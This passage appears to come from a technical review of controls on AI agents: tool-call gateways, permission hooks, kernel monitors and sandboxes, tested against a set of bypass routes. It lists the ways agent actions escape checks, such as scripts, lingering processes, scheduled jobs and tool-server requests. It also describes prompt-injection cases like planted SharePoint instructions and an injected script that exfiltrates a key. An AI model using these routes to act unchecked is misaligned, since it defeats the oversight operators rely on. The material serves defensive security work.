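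The next table gives results for three of the placements. "Depends" means the answer varies with how a company has connected the parts.

| Route | Gateway for web tool servers | Runtime's permission system | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool whose effect stays in the runtime's memory | Missed | Checked | Missed |
| A file or network operation by the runtime's own code | Missed | Missed | Checked |
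| A program that the runtime starts | Missed | Checked | Checked |
| A direct network connection | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| A request to a helper program on the same machine | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| A call to a web tool server | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| A call to a local tool server through a pipe | Missed | Checked | Checked |
| A call to a local tool server through another local channel | Missed | Checked | Checked |
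| A tool that calls another tool server | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| A task passed to a subagent | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| A job passed to a scheduler or background service | Missed | Missed | Depends |
| A process that continues after the tool call ends | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| Model output that takes effect without a tool call | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| A request to a tool server that isn't a tool call | Depends | Missed | Checked |
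| A request from a tool server back to the runtime | Missed | Missed | Checked |

Agent actions can bypass every check placed below the kernel through five routes: the runtime's own code, local helper programs, scheduled jobs, processes that continue after the call, and requests from a tool server. Adding a second gateway or permission system doesn't help, because these actions pass through neither. For example, a permission system can check the command that starts a process but not what that process does an hour later.

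The share of an agent's actions that a gateway checks depends on which routes the agent uses, not just on how many routes the gateway covers. A gateway that checks one route in 15 may check everything an agent does if the agent's only tools are on web servers behind that gateway. It would check almost nothing for a coding agent that works mainly through local commands.

Some entries in the analysis are doubtful. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as an example of operations that a permission system misses. But Claude Code passes a proposed tool call to hooks before running the call, so a request to read a `.env` file through one of these tools does reach a check. They also mark two routes as "depends" for a gateway alone but as missed for the same gateway plus a permission system. Adding a permission system shouldn't reduce what the gateway can check,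 so "depends" is probably right in both cases.

### What happened when the researchers ran the actions

Toyoda and colleagues then built all eight placements and ran the same 15 actions on each. The actions cover only four of the 15 routes: calls to web tool servers, calls to local tool servers through pipes, operations by the runtime's own code, and direct network connections. A program replayed the actions without a model, so each run was identical.

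A control's log can't show what the control missed. The researchers therefore used a separate sensor, Tracee, to record what happened in the Linux kernel, and compared its records with the control's decisions. They started each run only after the control had refused a test action that the policy had to deny. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would have seemed to miss actions.

For three of the deployments, the results were:

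| Deployment | Checked | Stopped by the network block | Took effect unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission system plus gateway | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Gateway for web and local tool servers, with direct connections blocked | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| ActPlane, a control in the kernel | 7 | 0 | 8 |

The totals in the middle row follow from the results for each type of action. The gateways came from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which companies can run themselves.

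The permission system and the gateway checked only the seven tool calls. They missed the other eight actions, which wrote files, started programs, accessed credentials or used the network directly. ActPlane checked seven of those eight, missing one of the two direct network actions, but it also missed all seven tool calls. It can check a channel only if it has a hook there, and its hooks didn't cover the channels that the missed actions used. The figure of 13 routes is therefore an upper limit for a control in the kernel, and ActPlane fell far short of it.

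Together, the permission system and ActPlane would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, and the network block would have stopped the remaining one. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers, but they didn't test this combination.

The researchers chose the mix of actions, so eight in 15 isn't an estimate of how often real agents escape their controls. For example, by their analysis, a permission system checks programs that the runtime starts as part of a tool call, but the test didn't include that route. The programs that the test did start went unchecked. An action counted as "checked" if it reached a control, even if the control made the wrong decision.

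Toyoda and colleagues also classified existing products by placement. They put Agent 365's tooling gateway and Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, with the gateways that always check only one route. They classified both from documentation, without running either product.

### What a control in the kernel can see

When an agent writes a script and runs it, a tool-call check may cover only the command that starts the script, not the actions the script takes. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) aims to enforce rules on such actions by using eBPF, a technique for running small programs inside the Linux kernel, to monitor the agent and every program it starts.

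ActPlane can also track where data came from. When a process reads a `.env` file, ActPlane labels the process, and the label spreads to the programs it starts and the files it writes. A rule can then stop any labelled process from connecting to an outside address. This is like the memory rule for the salary file, except that it keeps working when the data passes through a script. It has the same drawback, because it blocks a labelled process's harmless connections too.

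Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules from real coding projects, such as "run tests before committing". For each rule, a coding agent produced two sequences of actions that obeyed it and three that broke it. One violation was an ordinary tool call, one ran inside a script, and one was in a file that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 violations. A model judge, text-matching rules and a system that tracked data between tool calls each detected between 34% and 40%, and they detected almost none of the violations in harmless-looking files.

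ActPlane also wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 sequences that obeyed the rules (24%), while the other three systems did so in 24 to 28 sequences. Nearly all of ActPlane's mistakes came from rules that were too broad. An AI agent had translated these rules from ordinary English, so better translation might lead to fewer mistakes. ActPlane slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% and a demanding software build by less than 8.4%.

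Its developers promise that "every event delivered to a configured hook is checked". This promise is weaker than Anderson's requirement because an action without a hook delivers no event. This happened with the tool calls in the *guardscope* test. ActPlane doesn't inspect the contents of files, and a rule that names one program may not apply to another program with the same effect.

A control in the kernel also has no access to the reason for an action. It can detect that a program contacted a payment server, but not that John asked for a refund of $450. Its records include programs unrelated to the agent, and they don't identify the tool call that caused an event. *AgentBouncer* (2026) tries to supply this context by holding a program's request to the kernel while a language model decides whether the operation is safe and necessary for the user's task. To save time, it reuses earlier decisions.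 The model can also extend an approval to everything in a folder, so one mistaken approval could expose many files.

### Do the results apply to hosted agents?

The results apply only partly to Copilot Studio, because many of the 15 routes require the agent to be able to run programs on a computer. A Copilot Studio agent with an email tool and a customer database, for example, has no command line with which to start a background process. Toyoda and colleagues didn't classify Copilot Studio's webhook, but it most resembles the runtime's permission system, because the orchestrator requests a verdict before running a tool.

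But some of the routes have close equivalents in a hosted agent:

| Route in *guardscope* | Equivalent in Copilot Studio | What the decision service probably receives |
|---|---|---|
| A process that continues after the tool call | A tool that starts a long workflow in another system | A request for the start of the workflow, but not its later steps |
| A tool that calls another tool | The Computer Use tool, which makes its own series of clicks | One request for the whole task |
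| A task passed to a subagent | A subagent added to the main agent | A request for each of the subagent's tool calls |
| A request from a tool server back to the runtime | A question from an MCP server | Unknown |

The entries in the last column are inferences from Microsoft's request format, so a customer should test them. The customer can do this by building a harmless agent for each row and seeing which requests reach the decision service.

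Customers can compare the decision service's log with records from the systems the agent acts on, without relying on Copilot Studio's own logs. If the company's mail server recorded 500 messages from an agent and the decision service approved only 480, some messages probably took another route or went out after a timeout. This comparison works for mail servers and databases that the company controls, but not for a web address that nobody knew the agent was using. Customers can't repeat the full *guardscope* method, because they can't install a kernel sensor on Microsoft's servers.

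The *guardscope* results apply more directly to coding agents on laptops, because those agents can start programs and open connections. This is true even where Defender checks the agents' tool calls through hooks.

### Network limits and sandboxes

A company doesn't need to check every route if the unchecked ones can't do much harm. It can limit the harm by blocking all outgoing network traffic except to approved destinations. In the *guardscope* test, such a block stopped both direct connections without anyone having to judge their purpose. But it can't stop an agent from deleting local files or sending the wrong data to an approved destination.

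Copilot Studio customers don't control the network their agents run on, but they can limit which tools builders may connect. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026) warns that MCP tools can create "undocumented access paths" and recommends controlling them with data and connector policies.

A sandbox restricts files as well as network access. At its Build conference in June, Microsoft introduced Microsoft Execution Containers for agents on Windows. According to SC Media's *Microsoft introduces execution containers for AI agents*, developers declare which files and network resources an agent needs, and the Windows kernel enforces those limits. If a developer doesn't include the `.env` file, an agent following an injected instruction to read it should fail, whether it uses a tool, a script or a background process.

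Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* reports that the containers were in early preview in June, alongside isolated cloud computers for agents. Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* reports that Microsoft announced general availability in early October. But Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* says that tool calls and code "can run inside containers". An agent whose developer doesn't use them gets no protection from them. The same page says that Windows can tag the processes an agent starts, which should make it easier to separate the agent's activity from other activity in the kernel's records.

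A sandbox can also solve part of the coverage problem for a decision service. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kairos* that for a control on tool calls, complete coverage is "an assumption about the deployment rather than a property of the mechanism". Their system puts the whole agent in a small virtual machine. Changes to the user's working files and all network requests have to cross the machine's boundary, where Kairos can check them. A tool call and a script that do the same thing look the same at the boundary.

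Kairos can also postpone a decision, which Copilot Studio's webhook can't. Suppose instructions on a web page lead a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the code. Many projects use such scripts, so Kairos can't determine at first whether this one is harmful. It lets the agent continue working on a temporary copy of the files. If the script later tries to send out a private key, Kairos refuses the request and a model judge discards the script before it reaches the user's real files.

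On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without protection. A stricter version, which refused everything the policy couldn't approve by itself, stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks, compared with 85.1% under the normal version.

However, AgentDojo's tools are simulated and have no real boundary to cross, so Hempel and colleagues had to pass the tool calls to Kairos through an adapter. The results therefore test Kairos's decisions but not its coverage. The claim of full coverage rests on the design and on the assumption that the virtual machine has no other way out. Kairos also lets through all traffic to the model's provider, because an agent that uses a cloud model couldn't work otherwise.

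### Narrower permissions

Unlike a check on the agent's route, permissions apply however a request arrives, because the file store or database enforces them. If an agent's account can't open the salary file, the agent can't open it through a tool or a script. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) recommends giving agents managed identities with only the access they need, because agents chain actions across systems without a person approving each step.

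On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced a more flexible version called Dynamic Permissions. According to Clubic, an agent starts with no standing access and receives only what its current task requires, never more than its user has. Help Net Security adds that these permissions can shrink or expire as the task changes, and that Microsoft can require a person's approval for high-impact actions. A company can restrict a suspicious agent without changing the employee's own access.

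In the SharePoint scenario, an employee without access to transactions.pdf planted instructions that led an agent to open it. If that employee was also the agent's user, Dynamic Permissions should stop the agent from opening the file. But if the user was a colleague with access to the file, the limit based on the user's permissions wouldn't stop the attack. The attack would then fail only if the system recognised that the colleague's task didn't require the file.

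That is difficult when the task is broad. The invoice attack on the finance agent, for example, used only actions that were part of the agent's normal work. Setting the limits too tightly can also reduce the number of tasks agents complete, as happened under ActGov. Press reports of Microsoft's announcement gave no comparable figures for Dynamic Permissions.
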